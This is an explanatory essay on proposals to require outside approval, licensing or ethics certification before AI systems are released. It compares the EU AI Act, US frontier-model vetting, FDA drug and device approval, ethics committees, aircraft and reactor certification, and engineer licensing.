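# Should AI Systems Need Outside Approval Before Release? Proposals for Ethics Certification and Licensing

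## What it means to approve an AI system before release

Approval is permission from an outside body that a company must have before it can lawfully release an AI system. Makers of medicines and aircraft need such permission before they can sell their products. Most AI developers do not, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether they should.

Suppose one company wants to release a hiring tool, software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for an employer. Another wants to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models (laws usually define the class by the computing power used in training). Whose permission each company needs depends on where it sells. It also depends on how much power lawmakers give outsiders, what those outsiders examine, and what counts as a reason to refuse. Lawmakers make these choices before they consider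 any particular product.

### The ladder of rules

The options run from no special rule at all to control over training itself.

| Rule | How it works | Who decides about Monday |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Only general law applies, such as the law on discrimination or negligence | The company |
| Disclosure | The company must publish or file certain information, such as its safety procedures | The company, once it has disclosed |
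| Self-assessment | The company checks its own system against legal requirements and keeps the evidence | The company, which risks a penalty if it did the check badly |
| Voluntary certification | An outside assessor states that the system meets a standard, if the company asks | The company, though buyers may prefer a certified product |
| Compulsory outside assessment without a veto | An outsider must examine the system and report | The company, whatever the report contains |
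| Compulsory approval with a veto | An external body examines the system and may refuse | The external body |
| A permit to train | The developer needs permission before training starts, and perhaps again before release | The external body, months earlier |

The order is approximate in the middle because a company can ignore voluntary certification but not a legal duty to assess itself, even though only certification involves an outside assessor. Outright bans fall outside the order, since no assessor can approve a banned use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's 2024 law of that name, lists nine bans, including those on social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.

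California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers publish their safety frameworks and then release their models when they choose. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

Self-assessment requires more of the company. In the European Union, conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. For many AI systems, the maker carries it out alone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the steps from the AI Act in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and then checks the design and development process. Where the Act requires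 an outside assessor, the maker must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do the assessment.

Certification is a written statement by an assessor that a system, organisation or person meets a stated standard. It can be voluntary or compulsory. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a policy paper from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes voluntary certification as a way to help buyers navigate the market, and treats compulsory certification before release as a form of licensing. The inspection may be identical in both cases, but a bad result has different consequences. Suppose an assessor finds that the hiring tool rejects applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones with the same record. Under a voluntary scheme, the company goes without an optional certificate. If assessment is compulsory but carries no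 veto, the company receives an unfavourable report, which may be made public, but can still sell the tool. If release requires approval, the finding can stop the sale.

Requiring approval before development makes sense for the most capable models but not for the hiring tool. OpenAI told NTIA that it supported licensing future generations of the most capable models, and that a developer might need a licence before creating a model likely to surpass those already shown to be safe. SaferAI, a non-profit, wanted most of the risk assessment to happen before training, because training such models is extremely expensive and can itself be dangerous. Neither reason applies to the hiring tool, which can hardly harm applicants until an employer starts using it.

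### What an approver examines, and on what grounds

Suppose the hiring tool runs on the other company's frontier model. A law that requires approval for models would delay the developer's release but not the hiring company's. If the law instead required approval for applications in particular uses, the hiring company would need it, but the developer could release a model able to rank applicants, write malicious code and draft wills without approval, because it had not itself put the model to any of the listed uses. The EU's rules for high-risk systems take this second approach, setting stricter requirements for systems with certain uses, for instance in hiring, credit or policing.

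In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) goes furthest with the idea of approving uses. He defines a deployment as a combination of six things: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of the humans around it, the mechanisms for controlling it and shutting it down, and the intended use. Changing any one of them creates a new deployment that needs approval. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every file is therefore a different deployment from the same tool rejecting applicants on its own.

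Each deployment would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (how well its behaviour fits human goals and professional and legal norms), effects on third parties, control and auditability. The approver would approve it only if every score reached the threshold that the jurisdiction sets for that field, so excellent accuracy could not make up for missing logs. For this rule to work, a high risk score would have to mean low risk. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

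This is one engineer's proposal. It is precise, but it requires a separate decision for every combination of model, use and place. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of all AI systems, even without separate decisions for each combination.

An approver can instead examine the company. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, proposed to NTIA that certification for powerful systems should cover information security and safety culture as well as the technology. Approval of a company's procedures still applies after the next software update. But an organisation can follow all the right procedures and still deploy a biased or unsafe system, as Saparning points out about certificates for management standards.

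Updates complicate approval of the product itself. *Article 43* of the EU's AI Act, which covers conformity assessment, requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, but exempts changes to a continuously learning system that its maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment.

An approver can also examine a person, as a state does when it licenses doctors. In AI, this idea has been discussed mainly for the people who assess systems. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government unit, drew on conversations with experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and bioethics, and considered certifying both assessment firms and individual assessors. Such a certificate would help a company find a recognized assessor, but it would not show whether an AI system is fit to sell.

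An approver may refuse a system on grounds of safety, legality or ethics. Safety is the familiar ground, because a product may injure people or, in the case of a frontier model, help somebody break into a power company's computers. Legality is a narrow test, because the approver checks only whether the product meets rules that already bind it. Ethics certification goes further and tests a system against criteria such as fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight, some of which the law may not require. A hiring tool that never tells applicants why they were rejected may injure nobody and in many places break no law, but still fail on transparency.

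CDEI suggested compulsory rules for safety and robustness, and voluntary certification for qualities like fairness and explainability. It observed that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where safety concerns drove the compulsory rules. That is a reason to take such rules seriously for physical hazards, although the rarity of accidents does not by itself show how much the rules contributed. The accident record offers little evidence about fairness, because crashes are easy to recognise and count, while people who agree on every fact about a hiring tool can still disagree about whether it is fair.

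### Rules before harm and rules after it

Approval is meant to come before any harm occurs, while liability, fines and orders to withdraw a product come afterwards, though the prospect of paying also makes companies more careful beforehand. Much of the difference is in who has to prove whether a product is harmful. Three US advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argue in a passage NTIA quotes that companies should have to prove their products are not harmful. Otherwise, they say, the job falls to "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users".

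The hiring tool partly supports that argument. A rejected applicant seldom learns that software ranked her 400th, let alone why, so a rule that depends on her complaint may go unenforced for a long time. But the harm builds up over months, a court can calculate damages, and the company can turn the tool off. A frontier model that helps an attacker break into a hospital's network does its damage faster, and the developer may be unable to pay for it.

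Whether anyone can withdraw a model after release depends on how the developer released it. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, and a US government directive had that effect on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The directive came three days after the launch, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. But no directive can recall a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained system, once people outside the company have downloaded them.

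Most people who want rules before release also want oversight afterward. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another US advocacy group, warned NTIA that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. The usual remedy is post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a product's harms after release, with power to correct or withdraw the product. Saparning builds this into his certificates, which expire and which the issuer can revoke after a serious incident.

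### The two errors of an approver

Anyone who can veto a release may approve a harmful system or block a good one. A stricter approver makes fewer mistakes of the first kind but more of the second, and only better evidence reduces both.

Suppose companies submit 1,000 hiring tools in a year, and 50 of them discriminate badly. The approver's test catches 90% of the bad tools and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. It therefore blocks 45 bad tools and 95 good ones, and lets 5 bad ones through. More than two thirds of its refusals are mistakes, even though the test is right nine times out of ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the 45 bad tools would have done and how useful the 95 good ones would have been to employers and applicants.

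Let *p* be the chance that a system is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful system is released, and *B* the benefit people lose if a good one is refused. The expected loss is *pH* from release and (1 − *p*)*B* from refusal, so an approver who wants to minimize it refuses whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* and *B* are equal, the approver should refuse only systems that are more likely than not to be harmful. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the approver should refuse any system with more than a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful.

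Much of the disagreement over frontier models is about *H*, the size of the possible harm. Someone who thinks a model could help cause a catastrophe can favour a veto even while believing that nearly every model is harmless, whereas someone who expects ordinary software faults, which developers can patch, will think the same veto gives up a great deal to prevent very little harm. The formula can't resolve this disagreement, because nobody can measure *H* or *p*, the probability of harm, with any confidence for a new frontier model. It also leaves out competitors, although refusing one developer prevents less harm if a competitor abroad releases something similar the next month.

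Delay is a milder form of the second error, and it can prolong the effects of the first. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group, told NTIA that a licensing requirement could delay fixes for faults in products already on sale. If the hiring company discovers after approval that its tool is biased against older applicants, and every change needs a new decision, the biased version stays in use until the repaired one is approved.

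People are more likely to notice when an approver passes a harmful system than when it blocks a helpful one. The harmful system has victims and draws press coverage, whereas the people whom the blocked system would have helped mostly never find out. This gives approvers a motive to refuse when in doubt. Companies, and ministers who want growth, press them to approve, and which influence is stronger is likely to vary between agencies.

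### Where things stand in December 2026

In the European Union, neither company needs approval on Monday. The AI Act classes CV-sorting software as high-risk, but Article 43, in the European Commission's text, has makers assess hiring systems themselves, with no notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed even that duty until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. It also lets makers keep selling, without a new assessment, any type of system already on the market when the duties begin, as long as its design stays the same.

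The EU AI Act will require outside assessment of some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, and of AI in certain products that already need such assessment under other EU laws. The developer of a frontier model must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, but does not need approval before releasing it. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

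No US federal statute requires general approval for either product. The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. It expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would have government license private assessors.

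Whether the White House already approves AI models before release is disputed. After the June directive against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a preview at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, calls this licensing in all but name. A White House official denied giving approvals for releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The text of the voluntary framework might settle the question, but it was still secret in mid-October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were to be exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett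 reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

China comes closest to approval with a veto. It runs a filing scheme for generative AI services offered to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group that warns against copying the model, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

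## How medicine and engineering approve products and experiments

People who want AI systems to need approval usually have an existing industry in mind. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, lists air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents for licensing frontier models (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024). What gets approved varies by field. Drug regulators rule on a single product for stated uses, aviation regulators on a design, ethics committees on an experiment, and state engineering boards on a person. The most common example, according to AI Now, is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices.

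### A new drug, step by step

A drug company starts developing a drug without asking the FDA for permission. Its scientists study the compound in the laboratory and then test it in animals, usually at least one rodent and one non-rodent species, because a drug can affect species differently. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, these tests measure how much of the drug enters the blood, how the body breaks it down, how toxic the drug and its breakdown products are, and how quickly they leave the body.

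The company needs permission to test the drug on people. It files an investigational new drug application, which is technically a request for exemption from the federal ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. The application contains the results of the animal tests, manufacturing details, the trial plan and the qualifications of the people who will run the trial. It must also include written approval from an ethics committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a guide for members of Congress.

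The FDA then has 30 days to object, and if it doesn't, the trial may start. If reviewers believe the study would expose people to unreasonable risk, or can't tell whether it would, they impose a clinical hold, which lasts until the company has dealt with the problem. They can also halt a trial already running.

The government is trying to speed up this step. In June 2026 it proposed that qualified outside institutions help companies develop and review their plans for a drug's first trial in people, according to *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA formally announced the pilot in September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

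Drug trials run in three phases. In Phase I, researchers look for a tolerable dose and immediate side effects, usually in a few dozen people, who are often healthy volunteers. Phase II tests the drug in perhaps a few hundred patients with the disease and gives the first real evidence of whether it helps. Phase III may involve thousands of patients, and researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Companies often abandon a drug after one of these phases.

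Before the important trials, the company and FDA staff agree on the end points, the measurements that will decide whether the drug has worked. For a cancer drug, the end point might be how long patients live. A surrogate end point is a quicker substitute, such as whether tumours shrink. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for a company to run a trial, look through 40 measurements and claim success based on the one that improved.

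After the trials, the company submits a new drug application, which can have up to 15 sections. FDA physicians, chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians write separate assessments. Officials also analyse samples and inspect the factory. The FDA has to decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks in the proposed use, whether the label is right, and whether the company can make the drug consistently. For difficult cases, it may convene a panel of outside experts. It usually follows their advice but doesn't have to.

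Drug companies design their own trials within limits the FDA sets, then run and pay for them. The FDA examines the results but does not normally repeat the trials. An AI regulator that tested every model itself would be doing something the FDA mostly does not do for drugs.

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and for decades the FDA took this to mean at least two good trials. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In February 2026, two top FDA officials made this the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). The supporting evidence can be laboratory findings about how the drug acts, data from a related disease, or a second trial. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency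 developed and announced the change.

The FDA had already begun to read its statute more loosely, though the wording has not changed. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on a single study. A proposal for "an FDA for AI" therefore does not specify how much evidence a developer would need.

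If the application succeeds, the FDA sends an approval letter. Otherwise, it sends a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies and recommends ways to fix them. The company can then supply what is missing, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing.

FDA approval covers the uses listed on a drug's label, and the agency also approves the label's wording. The company may not promote the drug for anything else, although doctors can still prescribe it for other conditions. The system therefore depends on a trained professional between the product and the patient. People usually use frontier models without such a professional, and it is hard to say what uses a model's label would list. AI Now thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can test a model for safety and benefit in uses that haven't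 been thought of yet.

For serious diseases with no good treatment, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate end point, a measure thought likely to predict benefit. The company must then keep testing to confirm that patients benefit, and if they don't, the agency can withdraw the drug more easily than usual. This middle course between approval and refusal works only if the follow-up testing is done well.

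### After the drug is on sale

Even a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000. Companies must therefore report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients may also report reactions. The Congressional Research Service cites a figure of 1.2 million new reports to the agency in 2016.

These reports are hard to interpret. A patient who has a heart attack while taking a drug might have had one anyway, and a count of heart attacks means little without knowing how many people took the drug. In 2008 the FDA began work on Sentinel, a system that searches health records and insurance claims instead of waiting for people to report. By 2015 its partner organisations held data covering 178 million people, but in 2017 some researchers were still disappointed with its usefulness.

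Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still require a new warning, order further studies, restrict distribution or move to withdraw the drug, but AI Now judges that the agency's power drops sharply at that point. Before approval, a company has to satisfy the FDA to earn any revenue from the drug, whereas afterwards the agency has to make a case against a product that patients already use and that earns money.

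### How makers came to bear the burden of proof

The US Congress built this system over half a century, and the two biggest steps followed poisonings. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require sellers to prove anything before sale. The government had to find a bad product and then show that it broke the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the seller intended to defraud, which was hard to prove. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's history of itself, describes a worthless "cure" for diabetes and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it, both of which stayed legal.

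In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines that contained alcohol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. In 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

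If the FDA did not object, the 1938 Act still let a company start selling a drug 60 days after it filed. The company could also send an unapproved drug to doctors and ask them to try it on their patients, according to Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA account of the law that followed.

Thalidomide exposed both weaknesses. Doctors in some 20 countries prescribed the sedative for morning sickness, and in 1960 its American distributor applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, found the safety data incomplete and repeatedly refused approval, despite pressure from the company. By 1961 doctors abroad were linking the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. Kelsey's refusals kept thalidomide off the American market, but about 20,000 Americans still took it because their doctors were testing it.

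The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 barred new drugs from sale until the FDA approved them, so inaction by the FDA would now keep a drug off the market rather than let it through. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, although the thalidomide scandal had been about safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for stricter drug laws for two years, and the scandal gave him the votes. The law also set manufacturing standards and, as the FDA's *Part III* recounts, required informed consent from patients in trials.

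A company can still begin testing a drug on people if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, but it still cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Anyone drafting an approval law for AI has to choose whether developers may proceed when the regulator has not responded, and the choice matters most when the regulator is short of staff.

Congress also applied the new test to old products. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to examine whether some 4,000 drugs approved on safety alone since 1938 worked. Many did not, and the agency took them off the market over the following years. In 1970 an appeals court supported the FDA, holding that commercial success alone was not substantial evidence that a drug was safe and effective. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer who cited 100 million satisfied users as evidence for its system.

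### Medical devices and software that changes

Congress gave the FDA power over the sale of medical devices in 1976. The agency sorts these devices, which include software that reads X-rays, into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as bandages, most of which companies can sell without prior review. Class II includes powered wheelchairs and much diagnostic software. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves.

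A class III device generally needs premarket approval, which resembles drug approval. The company must provide scientific evidence, usually including trials on patients, that its own device is safe and effective. Before the FDA can require this for an older type of device, it must by law set out how much risk the requirement would remove and how much the public benefits from the device. Any approver has to weigh harm against lost benefit, but here the FDA does it once for a whole type of product.

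Most class II devices take a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the 1938 Act. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and if their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions and the company must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Laboratory tests are often enough. The FDA calls this decision "clearance" rather than "approval", but the company cannot lawfully sell a device that needs either one without it.

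Clearance is cheaper because it relies on an earlier judgment, and it is only as sound as that judgment. If hiring tools had a 510(k) route, a company could get clearance by showing that its tool ranked applicants much as an older tool did. If the older tool was biased, the new one could be cleared with the same bias. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can take a third route, De Novo classification, in which the FDA writes specific requirements for that type of device. Later devices can then use the first one as their predicate.

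All three routes depend on the product staying roughly the same. A company must usually apply again if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With software that learns, every retraining may be such a change. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised the predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the FDA reviews together with the original product. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, the company can later make those changes without a new application.

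The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results an updated version must achieve. The third assesses the plan's benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

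The agency uses two hypothetical examples to show when a change needs a new application. In the first, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided it still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The maker does so, passes the tests in the protocol, updates the label and tells users, so it needs no new application. In the second example, the maker retrains the software and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this improvement but must apply again, because the plan did not include it or a way to test it.

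In another example, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. The maker can add new smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in the plan, but it cannot switch to heat-sensing cameras or offer the software directly to patients without applying to the FDA again. In a third example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to apply again because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

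When the FDA compares a new device with a predicate, the statute also requires it to use the version of the predicate it originally cleared or approved and ignore later changes made under a plan. Otherwise one company's accumulated updates could become the baseline for a competitor's product, which could then be changed further under its own plan.

The FDA has authorised such plans for devices on all three routes, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. A plan would suit the hiring tool well, since its maker could promise to retrain it every quarter and keep any gap between age groups below a set figure. It would suit a frontier model much less, because developers often discover what a new version can do only after training it, like the company whose alarm unexpectedly turned out to be able to predict.

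### Ethics committees and experiments on people

Ethics committees review research projects rather than products, and they do so before the first participant enrols, to protect the people taking part. American law calls such a committee an institutional review board, or IRB. The university or hospital doing the research may run its own board, or a company may pay an independent one. A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution.

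The members read the research plan, the consent form and the recruitment material. They ask whether the researchers have reduced the risks as far as possible, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. They check that the researchers are choosing participants fairly, rather than picking prisoners or poor patients because they are easy to recruit. They also check how the researchers will protect participants' privacy and tell them what they are agreeing to.

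The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse. It can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Researchers must get its agreement before they change the plan, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. The institution's managers may block a study that the board has approved, but they can't authorise one it rejected. The veto is therefore held by board members who do not work for the government.

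The veto is narrow. Under the federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board reviewing a trial of the hiring tool would ask whether the applicants had consented and whether the trial might keep them from getting jobs, but not whether the finished tool would make hiring less fair across the country. The rules also generally cover only research that the federal government funds or that involves products the FDA regulates, so a software company that experiments on its own users with its own money usually doesn't need a board's approval.

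These committees exist because researchers abused people who could not refuse or did not know what was happening. After the Second World War, an American military court at Nuremberg tried German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its 1947 judgment set out ten principles, beginning with the voluntary consent of the subject. It left researchers themselves responsible for following these principles, which many American doctors regarded as a code for criminals.

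In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 studies in which researchers had put patients at risk, often without their knowledge. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would receive "some cells". That year the US Public Health Service began requiring committee review for research it funded. Since 1932 the service had itself been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, while telling them that they were receiving treatment. After penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it. A government panel reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. The study ended in 1972, after a former employee went to the press.

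Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which required review boards at institutions receiving federal health research money and created a commission to set out ethical principles. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report named three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In 1981 the government revised its rules to match, broadening the boards' membership and specifying what informed consent involves, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. The 1969 panel is a warning to anyone copying this model, because it reviewed an indefensible experiment and approved it.

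### Aircraft

An aircraft maker needs separate approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its design, its factory and each aircraft it builds. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work into seven phases.

The maker presents its proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate, the approval of the design. The maker and the FAA then settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the aircraft must meet. Most of these rules already exist, but the FAA writes special conditions for new features that existing rules don't cover. It can also grant exemptions or accept a different solution that gives equivalent safety. For example, the existing rules were written for older kinds of battery, so the FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787.

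The maker next writes a plan for showing that the design complies with each rule, through tests, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA has to accept the plan before the maker relies on it. The maker then builds prototypes, and inspectors check that they match the drawings, because a flight test proves little about a design if the aircraft differs from it. The FAA then oversees ground and flight tests, and the maker corrects whatever goes wrong. The FAA lets makers' own employees carry out many checks on its behalf, which drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

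If an aircraft design meets every applicable rule, the FAA issues a type certificate. The textbook *Airworthiness* points out that this certificate alone does not allow anyone to fly the aircraft. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in safe operating condition.

To get a production certificate, an aircraft maker must pass an audit of its organisation, factory and quality system. It can then obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds without proving each one separately, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. A maker without this certificate can build for up to six months under the type certificate alone, which approves the design, but it must make every aircraft available for government inspection. Auditing the process thus replaces repeated checks of the product, but only after the design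 has passed. An AI regulator would have little need for the factory audit because copies of software are identical, but the version on a company's servers may differ from the one the regulator tested.

A major change to an aircraft's design needs an amended or supplemental type certificate, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. A company other than the original maker can hold a supplemental certificate, as firms that turn passenger jets into freighters do. The company has to show that the modification and its effects are safe, but it doesn't have to certify the whole aircraft again. The same division of work might suit a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's frontier model, if the model had already passed some kind of review.

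The FAA can still restrict aircraft after approving their design. When it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict them. In January 2013, after batteries overheated on two 787s within ten days, the FAA grounded the American 787 fleet with an emergency directive. Flights resumed that spring, after Boeing redesigned the battery system and the FAA approved the fix. The FAA could enforce the order because it knew where every aircraft was and airlines could not hide them, whereas there is no comparable list of who has copies of an open-weight AI model.

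### Nuclear reactors

Reactor licensing comes closest to the permit to train that some people propose for AI, because a company needs permission before it builds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two long-established routes. In the older one, the company gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating licence, so it can spend billions on a plant without knowing whether it will be allowed to run it. The newer route, introduced in 1989, combines both permissions in one licence, but before loading fuel the company must still satisfy the NRC that the finished plant meets criteria written into that licence. The NRC can also certify a standard design once, so that builders at different sites don't have to justify it again.

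An applicant for a nuclear reactor license submits a safety analysis covering possible accidents and the systems meant to stop them. The applicant has to rely on calculations, experiments on components and experience at other plants, because a meltdown can't be tested in a full-sized reactor. Frontier AI developers can't test catastrophic misuse by causing it either, and they have far less operating experience and no settled physics on which to base calculations.

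Once a plant is running, its owner may make a change without prior approval if a written evaluation shows, among other things, that the change would not raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. Changes that don't meet these conditions need a licence amendment. The people who operate the controls also need personal licences.

### The engineer who signs

American states rely heavily on the engineer who signs a bridge's drawings, and do not usually test the design the way the FAA tests an aircraft. To get a licence from the state board, an engineer normally needs to earn an accredited degree, pass an exam, complete about four years of supervised work and pass a second exam. A licensed engineer gets a seal, and takes personal responsibility for a design by sealing it. Local officials usually check the plans before they issue a building permit, but they rely on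 the seal for much of the engineering.

A state licensing board can revoke an engineer's licence. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed replacing each long hanging rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineers' firm approved the drawings without doing the calculation that would have revealed the problem, and Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible. An engineer who loses a licence loses a career, so a company that wants a dangerous design has to find an engineer willing to take that risk.

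Most states, however, exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products. The people who design cars, aircraft and phones therefore usually need no licence, and the same exemption would probably cover an AI developer's staff. Software engineers had their own licensing exam from 2013 until 2019, when the national body that runs the tests dropped it after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers or laws required the licence, so few people had a reason to get one.

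### The systems compared

| | What the decision covers | Who decides | Main evidence | When something changes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | One drug for stated uses, its label and its manufacture | FDA | Animal tests and human trials run by the company | The company applies again for a new use, a new dose or a major manufacturing change | The company pays for trials and fees; taxpayers fund part of the review |
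| Device, premarket approval | One device for a stated use | FDA | Laboratory tests and usually trials on patients | Changes that affect safety or effectiveness need a supplement, unless an agreed plan covers them | As for drugs |
| Device, 510(k) | A device's equivalence to an older one | FDA | Comparison with the older device, often through laboratory tests | Significant changes need a new clearance, unless an agreed plan covers them | As for drugs |
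| Experiment on people | The research plan and consent process | Ethics committee, plus the FDA for new drugs | The plan, consent form and earlier findings about risk | The committee must agree first, except in an emergency | The institution, or the company through fees |
| Aircraft | The design, the factory and each aircraft | FAA | Analysis, inspections, ground and flight tests | Major changes need an amended or supplemental certificate | The maker pays for tests; taxpayers fund the FAA's review |
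| Nuclear reactor | Construction and operation at a given site | NRC | Safety analysis and environmental review | The owner may make minor changes alone; others need a licence amendment | The applicant, whom the NRC bills by the hour |
| Professional engineer | A person's competence | State board | Degree, examinations and supervised work | A licensed engineer must take responsibility for the revised design | The engineer, through examination and licence fees |

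## The case for ethics certificates and ethics committees

Supporters of ethics certification want whoever approves AI systems to check whether they treat people fairly, because a hiring tool can run for years without a technical fault and still reject qualified applicants for unfair reasons. The agencies that approve drugs and aircraft don't check products for fairness.

### Harms that buyers cannot see

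Proponents argue that AI can do ethical as well as technical harm. A hiring tool can be unfair. A shopping assistant can manipulate customers, for instance by identifying which ones are lonely and keeping them talking. Benefits-office software can take control away from people if a clerk who sees that a decision is wrong cannot change it. These systems may all be working as their makers intended, so they would pass a test for faults. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, give the example of face recognition that works equally well on everybody but that an authoritarian government can still use to track down dissidents.

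Buyers can't easily see such harms. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues explain why in *AI Certification* (2021), using two terms from research on markets. Buyers can detect a credence attribute only after many observations. An employer who buys the hiring tool sees which applicants it recommends, but would need thousands of applications, along with the applicants' ages and origins, to discover a bias. Outsiders cannot observe a Potemkin attribute at all. For example, only people inside the company know whether the developer tested the tool properly before selling it.

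If buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one gains nothing from its extra work. A certifier can collect the results that no single employer has, or inspect the developer's records on site. Buyers can then give careful developers credit for their work, which gives careless ones a reason to improve.

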